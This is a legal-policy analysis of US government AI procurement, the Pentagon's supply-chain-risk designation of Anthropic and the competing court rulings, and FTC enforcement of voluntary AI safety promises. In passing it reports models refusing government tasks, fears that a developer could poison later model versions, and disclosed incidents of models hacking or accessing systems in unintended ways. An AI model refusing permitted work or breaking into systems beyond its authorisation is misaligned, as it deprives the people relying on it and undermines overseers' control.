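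Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy issued its instructions on 8 May. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a full contract clause that is more demanding than M-26-04 in several ways. The contractor must test for bias, check every year that the system still complies and correct material bias at its own expense. It must also give advance written notice of changes to the model, its training data or its safety policies that are reasonably likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of its answers. On request, it must describe how it tried to break the system's safeguards before deployment.

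If the department finds a material breach, it sends the contractor a written notice and sets a period for fixing it. After that, it can withhold payment for the affected work, stop using parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract. In his order, Trump had also told agencies to make a vendor in default pay for removing its model, but the department's clause does not include this requirement.

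The clause does not cover the department's management and operating contracts, which account for most of its spending. Companies and universities run most of the national laboratories under these contracts. Officials found the rules too complicated to apply to research and promised further guidance.

According to The Vanguard USA, which relied on a report by DefenseScoop, the Pentagon followed on 20 October by giving officials three templates: one for choosing which disclosures to demand, one for solicitations and one for contracts. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors get 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer. The official who issued the templates said compliance with the president's order and OMB's memorandum was mandatory, but he let each part of the department adapt the wording to the purchase.

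Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports a concern that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly and deter smaller companies. According to *Governance as a “Blocker”*, the Pentagon's January AI strategy had already made "model objectivity" a primary purchasing criterion without defining it. A start-up may decide not to bid for its first defence contract if, unlike a large contractor, it has no lawyers to advise it on what an official is likely to want.

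### One clause from the agency to the model developer

The Energy Department's clause applies to subcontractors "at all tiers", so it is a flow-down clause, which a contractor must impose on its own suppliers. For example, the department might hire an engineering company that reviews power grid plans mainly with an AI assistant. The assistant might run on a cloud platform that provides a model trained by a frontier developer.

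After signing the clause, the engineering company must put it in its subcontract with the cloud platform, with the company's own representatives taking the place of the government's contracting officer. The company therefore has to police its supplier on the department's behalf. If the platform has added its own filters or further training to the model, the platform must explain on request how they are likely to affect the answers.

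But the platform cannot describe the training data or promise early warning of a new version without information from the developer. Vought acknowledged that what an agency could learn would depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate. If the developer refused, the platform might offer federal customers a competitor's model instead.

The developer might also argue that it is not a subcontractor, because it sells the same access to everyone and does not know about the grid project. That argument could defeat the flow-down clause but not a term in the developer's own contract with the platform. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) advises contractors to write the government's documentation and quality requirements into their agreements with LLM developers. A developer with thousands of business customers would probably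 prepare one set of documents for all of them, so a hospital might receive the same warning of a model change as the Energy Department.

Contractors also risk fraud claims. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly or recklessly submits a false claim for federal payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. Tillipman points out that prime contractors certify that they meet their contracts' requirements, so a failure by an AI supplier can make that certification false.

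The false statement must be material, meaning that it matters to the government's decision to pay. The Energy Department's clause describes its requirements as material, which helps the government, but the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a label alone is not enough. If the department kept paying contractors that it knew had skipped their bias tests, a later fraud claim over those tests would be weak.

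A developer with no government contract could be liable too, because the Act covers anyone who knowingly causes another company to submit a false claim. A developer that invented its test results would be at risk, but probably not one that honestly misjudged its model's neutrality.

### How FedRAMP and CMMC hardened

Tillipman expects the frontier review to follow the path of two cybersecurity schemes. One of them, FedRAMP, checks the security of cloud services and began in 2011 as OMB guidance to agencies. In practice, companies soon needed its approval to sell those services to the government, and Congress wrote the scheme into law in 2022.

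CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for its contractors, developed from a 2010 executive order that set up a government-wide system for controlling sensitive but unclassified information. A standard clause now requires contractors to hold the certification level their contract specifies.

Companies that fail to stop a requirement can still weaken it later. Industry pressure narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years. Its second phase, due in November 2026, would have required many contractors to hire outside assessors instead of assessing themselves. On 13 July the Pentagon's chief information officer suspended the move to this phase, according to a purchasing memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department.

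Both schemes protect the government's own information, so it has a clear reason to include them in its contracts. A president who uses contracts to change how companies treat everyone else needs a stronger legal argument.

### Carter's wage and price standards

The leading American case concerned a policy much like the British one that Daintith studied. In November 1978 President Carter ordered the Council on Wage and Price Stability to set voluntary anti-inflation standards for the whole economy. Annual pay rises were not to exceed 7 per cent, and companies were to raise prices at least half a percentage point more slowly than they had in 1976 and 1977. The council would publish the names of companies that did not comply.

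Carter also told agencies to require compliance from their contractors. Department of Justice lawyers had approved this twelve days earlier in *Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949* (1978). Officials applied the rule to new contracts above $5 million, which they expected to cover about $50 billion of purchases, or roughly two-thirds of the total. A contractor had to certify that it met the standards. If the council found that it did not, the agency could end the contract and bar the company from future work. Officials could waive these penalties for an essential product with no other supplier, for a company that would not survive them, or for one that agreed to comply and cut its price.

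Labour unions sued, and a trial judge blocked the programme on 31 May 1979. Three weeks later, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit reversed his ruling by six votes to three.

Chief Judge Wright (1979), in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn*, found Carter's authority in the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. Congress passed it to create an "economical and efficient system" for government purchasing, and it lets the president issue directives he considers necessary for that purpose. Wright thought economy and efficiency covered more than the lowest price at the time of purchase. Presidents had long put wider conditions in contracts, most prominently bans on racial discrimination, and Congress had not objected.

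The court still required a "sufficiently close nexus" between Carter's programme and those two aims. Wright found this link in the government's likely savings. Agencies negotiated most large contracts instead of taking the lowest bid, so a limit on price rises would hold down what they paid. If most companies complied, the government's other purchases would cost less too. If the programme slowed inflation, the government would save more. Some low bidders would lose contracts, but Wright accepted the president's judgment that the savings would outweigh this. He insisted that the ruling was not "a blank check", and two judges in the majority wrote separately to stress how narrow it was.

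The unions also relied on the council's statute, which stated that nothing "in this Act" authorized mandatory controls on wages or prices. Wright answered that the programme was not mandatory, because nobody has a right to a government contract and a company that disliked the terms could sell elsewhere. He added that the disclaimer covered only the powers in that statute, while the contract rule rested on the Procurement Act.

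The second answer matters for frontier AI because the disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 is limited in the same way. On Wright's reasoning, the disclaimer would not stop an agency from relying on purchasing law to require the review.

### The dissent

Judge MacKinnon thought that Congress had passed the 1949 Act to improve how the government bought and disposed of its own goods. The Act's sponsor in the House had complained that one agency would buy new goods while another sold off the same goods cheaply. MacKinnon found nothing in the debates suggesting that members meant to let presidents manage the national economy, and he noted that Congress had always closely supervised wage and price controls itself.

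He also disputed that the rule would save the government money. Suppose two suppliers can each make a part for $25, and one charges $26 while the other charges $30. If their costs rise by $3, the cheaper supplier has to raise its price sharply and breaks the standards, while the more expensive one can absorb the increase and comply. The government must then buy from the more expensive supplier, even though the other still charges less. The rule also applied to a contractor's whole business, so a company could lose a federal contract over the wages it paid for unrelated work.

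MacKinnon rejected the claim that the programme was voluntary. He wrote that a company would rather pay a $10,000 fine than lose a contract worth more than $400 million. Judge Robb, who also dissented, noted that the government had conceded it would lose the case if the standards were mandatory.

MacKinnon worried most that the majority's reasoning had no limit. He warned that a president could use it to set a minimum wage for contractors, or to forbid them to deal with any company that ignored the president's guidelines. He thought that if the Act went that far, Congress had unconstitutionally given away its power to make law.

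His example of the two suppliers is a good answer to Wright's claim of immediate savings wherever suppliers compete. Wright had a better case where an agency was bargaining over price with its only realistic supplier, but MacKinnon pointed out that the waivers would probably exempt many of those contracts. That leaves the benefits of lower inflation, and a president could claim some benefit of that kind for almost any economic policy.

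### Strikers, vaccines and wages

Government lawyers later interpreted *Kahn* broadly. In a legal opinion on the Medical and Public Health Law Site, they said the case rejected a narrow view of the Act and confirmed the president's "broad-ranging authority". In 2003 the court that decided *Kahn* upheld an order requiring contractors to post notices telling workers of their rights not to pay for some union activities, although it admitted that the link to efficiency might seem weak.

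But in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit held that the president could not use contracts to take away a freedom that federal labour law gave employers. The law let them permanently replace striking workers, and President Clinton had barred companies that did so from large federal contracts. The government argued that it was only choosing its suppliers, as any customer may. The court replied that Clinton was setting labour policy for companies that employed about 26 million people. Evidence that the order saved the government money would not have made it lawful, because the order conflicted with labour law.

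Laurence Silberman, the judge who wrote *Reich*, had been a lawyer in *Kahn* for members of Congress who supported the unions. In their brief, they warned that a ruling for Carter might let presidents ban companies from government work for breaking labour law. Wright answered in a footnote that such an order might raise serious questions.

President Biden's 2021 vaccine rule is the closest precedent for enforcing guidance through contracts. His order required contractors to follow a federal task force's guidance, which told them to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. The standard clause bound them to the guidance as amended, including the task force's answers to frequently asked questions, so the task force could change contractors' legal duties by updating a web page.

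Three appeals courts upheld orders blocking the rule: the Eleventh Circuit in August 2022, the Fifth that December and the Sixth in January 2023. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days and finish contracts on time. The Sixth Circuit replied that the Procurement Act concerns the efficiency of the government's contracting system, not the health of its contractors' staff. The Fifth Circuit said such an important policy needed clear permission from Congress, a requirement known as the major questions doctrine. The Ninth Circuit upheld the rule in April 2023 but withdrew its decision after Biden dropped the policy.

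The courts then divided over a minimum wage for contractors, an issue MacKinnon had predicted they might have to consider. Biden had ordered it raised to $15 an hour in 2021. In *Bradford v. Department of Labor* (2024), the Tenth Circuit upheld the order, even for river-rafting companies that sold nothing to the government and only held permits to operate on federal land. The Ninth Circuit rejected the order that November in *Nebraska v. Su*. The Fifth Circuit upheld it in February 2025, although that court had rejected the vaccine rule two years earlier. One possible explanation is that Congress had set minimum pay for some contractors since at least the 1960s, while vaccination was a new subject for contract terms.

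The Supreme Court declined to hear *Bradford* in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the $15 wage in March, so the disagreement over the Act is unresolved.

### The nexus test and where courts differ

Under the resulting test, the president's condition must be closely enough linked to economy and efficiency in government purchasing, and it must not conflict with another statute. A condition that meets both requirements can still fail for another reason, such as unlawfully restricting speech.

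Courts disagree mainly about the first part. The D.C. Circuit has accepted a plausible explanation of how the condition might save money or improve performance. The Sixth Circuit wanted the condition to improve the government's own purchasing. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits wanted clearer permission from Congress when a president used contracts to decide a major public question. In *Nebraska v. Su*, the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the Act's general aims as a source of power.

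Purchasing terms can also fail when they reach too far down the supply chain. In *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), the government had classed insurers that sold ordinary workers' compensation policies to federal contractors as subcontractors, and demanded that they draw up plans for hiring minorities and women. The Fourth Circuit found the link to the cost of federal contracts too remote to justify the demand. A frontier developer whose model reaches an agency only through a cloud platform and an engineering company could make a similar argument, though its model would be a much larger part of the work than an insurance policy.

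A clause about the accuracy of the model that an agency is buying would probably satisfy any of these courts, because it describes the product. A clause that made a supplier submit all its future models for review before selling them to anyone would be much harder to justify, because it would apply to the supplier's whole business, as Carter's standards did. The government could argue that the review might save it money by preventing a major cyberattack. The D.C. Circuit might accept that argument, but the Sixth Circuit probably would not.

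## Exclusion from government business and the Anthropic rulings

After Anthropic refused to sign a contract clause in February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. This designation lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Hegseth relied on two statutes. One court struck down the designation under the first, and another upheld it under the second.

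The Pentagon was asking Anthropic to remove restrictions on its models, so the dispute tests the use of exclusion to pressure a company, not a safety rule. It is still the best evidence of what American officials may lawfully do to a company that refuses a request that no statute backs.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

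The Pentagon mostly used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Its usage policy allowed some uses that the public version's policy did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

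In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let officials and contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth told his officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, though no statute obliged suppliers to accept it.

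Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would give Americans little protection. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

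The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say over lawful military operations. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei confirmed that the company did not object to that use. No commander would want to depend on a supplier's answer during an operation. But the obvious remedy was to buy a different model, and Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns.

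At that meeting he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term and threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

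### Two posts and two letters

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and similar users to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to make the designation, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban covered even business unrelated to their military work.

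Agencies began cutting Anthropic off within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

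The formal justification came after the posts. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk, dated 2 March, and Hegseth made his formal determinations the next day. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters, one citing 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the other 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

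Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The 2018 Act lets an excluded company petition the D.C. Circuit directly within 60 days, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The rest of the case, including the challenge to the two posts, went to Judge Lin in San Francisco.

Lin temporarily blocked the posts and the § 3252 designation on 26 March. The injunction (Lin, 2026) left the Pentagon free to change supplier by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the judges gave more weight to the military's need to secure AI "during an active military conflict" than to one company's finances. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) stresses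 that the judges had not yet considered whether the designation was lawful.

### The wording of the two statutes

Congress passed § 3252 in the defence authorization act for 2011 because it worried that foreign powers could tamper with the military's computer systems through suppliers. Seven years later it gave agencies the broader power in § 4713. Lin's order quotes the definition of "supply chain risk" in § 3252, and a National Law Review article quotes the main parts of the definition in § 4713.

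| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Acts named | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" | the same two, and "extract data" |
| General phrase that follows | "or otherwise subvert" | "or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | a national security system | covered information technology products |
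| Purchases affected | the Pentagon's, for sensitive systems | those of agencies across the government |
| Where to challenge it | a federal district court | the D.C. Circuit |

"Adversary" suggests an enemy, while "any person" includes a loyal supplier. "Subvert" suggests working against a system from within, while "manipulate" can simply mean to handle or control something.

But both lists begin with sabotage and malice, and judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the words before it. For example, a museum rule that forbids anyone to "smash, deface or otherwise alter" a painting probably doesn't stop a restorer from cleaning it. The D.C. Circuit had to decide whether Anthropic was more like a saboteur or someone making changes in good faith, and whether the difference mattered.

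Under either statute, the Secretary must also find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin decided almost every claim in Anthropic's favour. The easiest claim to decide was the challenge to Hegseth's ban on business between Anthropic and military contractors. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban, and argued that Hegseth therefore could not have meant it as an order. Lin rejected that argument and treated the ban as an order. Nobody had withdrawn it, and she noted that the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

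Lin then held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252. Michael's memorandum had claimed that it did because the company's terms amounted to an "operational veto". She thought the statute covered covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly for months.

The technical evidence also went against the Pentagon. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they use it. Government lawyers dropped the argument that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation and argued instead that the company might poison a later version. Lin answered that many defence suppliers could do the same. She concluded that Anthropic differed from them only because it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

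Hegseth had also skipped steps meant to prevent misuse of the power. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth's notices to Congress also left out the discussion of less intrusive measures that the statute requires. Lin found the government's whole explanation pretextual. Michael had produced his assessment one business day after Hegseth announced the decision, and the government changed its account of the danger during the litigation.

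The first of her two constitutional holdings was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had written that the risk rose as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive.

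The government argued that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. Lin replied that the two limits had been in place for two years, during which officials praised the company and gave it security clearances. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public.

The evidence on motive is more mixed than her ruling suggests. During those two years the Pentagon had mostly not asked Anthropic to drop the limits, so both the refusal and the publicity were new. Hegseth's ultimatum concerned the contract term, and he delivered it two days before Amodei's public statement, although Amodei had already published an essay and given an interview on the subject. The breadth of the measures is better evidence of retaliation, since they included a ban on Claude at the federal housing finance regulator, which does nothing to protect a weapons system.

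Lin's second constitutional holding was that the government should have given Anthropic its reasons and a chance to answer them before labelling it a threat. She thought this would have been useful because the company could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models.

Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using its products, because it had not argued the point fully enough. Lin also rejected one of the company's statutory claims against five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, whose measures looked provisional.

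The judge set aside the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's order, and granted a permanent injunction that also barred agencies from complying with Trump's directive. The government did not get the seven-day delay it asked for. It can still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to change supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but a much weaker reason to forbid a military contractor to use Claude for its civilian customers.

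### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. At the May hearing, Katsas had suggested that the lawyers set aside "all the crazy rhetoric" and the fear of a remote off switch, since the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

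Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation when it trains the model not to do certain tasks. He accepted that the company may have "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but he read the definition as covering what a supplier does, regardless of motive. On this reading, Anthropic could count as a risk without being hostile or deceitful.

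The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov once the Pentagon had deployed it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court was satisfied because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited occasions when the model had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had resolved those problems. Lin had considered one such episode, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and saw no sign of malice or even carelessness.

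This reasoning doesn't quite match the original dispute. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms, whereas the court was worried about restrictions trained into the model. A developer that accepted "all lawful uses" could still train its models to refuse things, so if the ability to manipulate a model were enough, every AI developer would be a supply chain risk. Anthropic differed because its refusal to accept "all lawful uses" gave the Pentagon a reason to expect restrictions it did not want, and Katsas's approach treats that refusal as evidence of the risk rather than the risk itself.

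Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have ended its contracts without calling the company a threat. Katsas thought that ending them for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging, and he noted reports that Anthropic's value had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Lin had given little weight to similar evidence because the company had grown while her injunction protected it. Katsas also accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of each system that used Claude.

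He also rejected the constitutional claims. He held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough because the government had needed to act quickly. He found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, which he attributed to the contract dispute. The Pentagon had tolerated the advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI.

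Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, in keeping with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith, merely because officials disliked it. The National Law Review article gives the ordinary example of a company that rents out software and can cut off customers who don't pay. Such a company could also "deny" the government the use of its product.

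The majority's best argument is that Congress had the older definition available in 2018 and chose broader terms. But Henderson's reading also gives the broader terms some effect, since it would still cover a deceitful supplier with no connection to a foreign enemy. Her reading seems better, because almost every software company controls what its product does, and Congress is unlikely to have meant to call them all supply chain risks. The rule about less intrusive measures could in theory limit the majority's reading, but the majority applied it leniently.

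### How both rulings can stand

The statutory holdings do not conflict. A company that falls outside § 3252 because it is not an adversary can still fall within § 4713 because it controls how its product works. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252, the narrower statute.

The constitutional holdings are much harder to reconcile. They differ partly because the judges reviewed different actions. Lin considered the government-wide ban, the ban on contractors and the § 3252 designation together, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the Pentagon's use of § 4713. Retaliation is easier to infer from the wider measures. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day and about the same company, so he is unlikely to have been punishing speech with one and settling a contract dispute with the other. He may have had both motives each time, in which case the judges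 disagreed about whether the contract dispute alone would have led him to act. Neither court has to follow the other, because appeals from Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other agencies can still buy Claude, and contractors can still use it in work for other customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed that the government had to win only once to put contractors at risk.

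The standard contract clause covers products used "as part of the performance of the contract", but it is unclear how far the exclusion extends. For example, an aircraft manufacturer might use one accounting system that includes Claude for both military and civilian work. The National Law Review article predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question. If many do, the lawful exclusion will have some of the effect of the ban that Lin struck down.

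### The rehearing petition and the California appeal

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the petition argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the notice the statute requires, that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the judges had ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

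The due process argument has some merit. In August the same court had held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Lin relied on that decision nine days later.

Former national security officials, including Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the petition (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the administration urged the full court to deny it, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled by then.

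In California, the government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A National Law Review article published after the September decision reported no further action in the California case since the permanent injunction.

Congress could also change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the July hearing before Lin, mentions a defence bill that would prohibit designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. Such a bill would help Anthropic only if it covered § 4713 as well as § 3252.

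### What a refusal can lawfully trigger

Under both rulings, the government may stop buying from a company that declines its terms, provided that it follows purchasing law and is not punishing speech. Neither ruling supports a ban on all dealings between that company and government contractors. The difficult cases fall between these two, where officials use a statutory power to exclude a company that has refused a non-statutory request.

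If the Pentagon asked a developer to submit its next model for government testing before release and the developer publicly declined, section 3252 would be a poor basis for excluding it, because an open refusal is not sabotage. Section 4713 is more promising for the Pentagon, but the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion because of what the company did to its product, and a developer that declines a test has done nothing to its product. Officials could reply that an untested model might contain hidden restrictions or faults, and judges might defer to them on national security. The officials' case would be stronger if the developer's earlier models had refused military tasks.

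They would also need to explain why buying a different model was not enough. The D.C. Circuit accepted a clean break because Claude was already in many Pentagon systems, and removing it piece by piece would have been slow and uncertain. That reason would not apply to a developer whose models the department had never used.

The government can use the majority's reading more easily to oppose safety restrictions than to support them. A developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is manipulating its design in Katsas's sense, even if another part of the government asked for the change. If the Pentagon depended on a model with the filter that Anthropic added to end the June export controls, it could treat that filter as grounds for exclusion even though the Commerce Department required it for release.

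## Voluntary promises and technical guidance enforced through general law

General laws on advertising and injury can give voluntary guidance some force even when a developer sells nothing to the government and so has no contract to lose. If a developer publicly promises a safety practice and doesn't follow it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, may be able to treat the promise as deceptive. If a model causes harm, the victim may sue for negligence and use published guidance to show what a careful developer would have done.

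### Broken promises as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To prove deception under its 1983 policy, the FTC must show that a company's statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use what they buy. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

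A company can break this law by abandoning a practice it promised to follow, even if no law required the practice. Toysmart, an online toy shop, told customers it would never share their personal information, then offered its customer list for sale when the business failed in 2000. No general federal privacy law forbade the sale, but the FTC sued over the broken promise. The FTC can also act on a promise to follow someone else's code. In 2012 it accused Google of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, partly because Google had claimed to follow an advertising industry code that required honest disclosure. A developer could face a similar claim if it advertised its participation in the voluntary framework but kept a covered frontier model out of it.

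The usual remedy is an order, often part of a settlement, that forbids the company from misleading people in the same way again. Such an order commonly lasts twenty years and may require regular outside assessments. Its weakness is that a company usually isn't fined for its first deception. FTC investigations can end in civil penalties, as ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes, but in a deception case the agency can normally seek them only after a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for breaking an order from the year before, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking one from 2012.

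Refunds have also been harder to get since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use its quickest route to court to recover customers' money. Customers cannot sue under section 5 themselves.

State law fills part of this gap. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI for civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports their allegation that OpenAI misled users about how well it had tested ChatGPT. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them. The states are suing over OpenAI's public statements about a product, which are a firmer basis for a deception claim than a company's statements to the president about its internal controls.

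### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That same day, Trump ordered officials to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

Each company made four commitments:

- to run robust internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
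- to give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work
- to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them
- to designate an independent committee of its board to oversee this work

Trump called the Accord self-policing. He said he would name someone to oversee it, but when reporters asked whether it was binding, he answered "morally". The Accord has no enforcement clause. Its signatories accept only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies had already taken or promised some of the steps, as AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted.

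Officials and the companies added dates on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor. The companies are also to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls by then, according to the fuller quotation of the White House statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls. They "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA (2026).

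If a signatory has still not hired an auditor on New Year's Day, the FTC could quote the Accord, in which the signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The company would have several answers. The deadline comes from a White House statement, so the company may never have advertised it. People choosing a chatbot may not care who audits its maker. And a company that is running late has not necessarily misled anyone about its plans. The FTC would have a much better case if the company told hospitals on its website that an independent auditor checked its controls when no auditor had started work.

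The January milestones are even harder to enforce. A company that has said only that it aims to hold a meeting by a certain date can miss the date without breaking its word. The reported terms also don't specify what the minimum standards must contain, so a company could arguably meet the deadline for them with a two-page policy.

The riskiest word for the signatories may be "ensure". They promised controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". After another break-in, the FTC could argue that customers took this as a promise about how the models would behave. The company would reply that it had only described the purpose of the controls, and that no careful reader would have expected perfection from an industry that had just disclosed several such incidents.

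The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which would make a broken promise easier to prove. But Crowell & Moring's lawyers warn that this could raise antitrust problems. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

### The FTC inquiry

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, the day after the companies signed the Accord. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation covers Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that the other two had used to analyse safety incidents. Other evaluators may now consider the legal risk more carefully before agreeing to work as external auditors.

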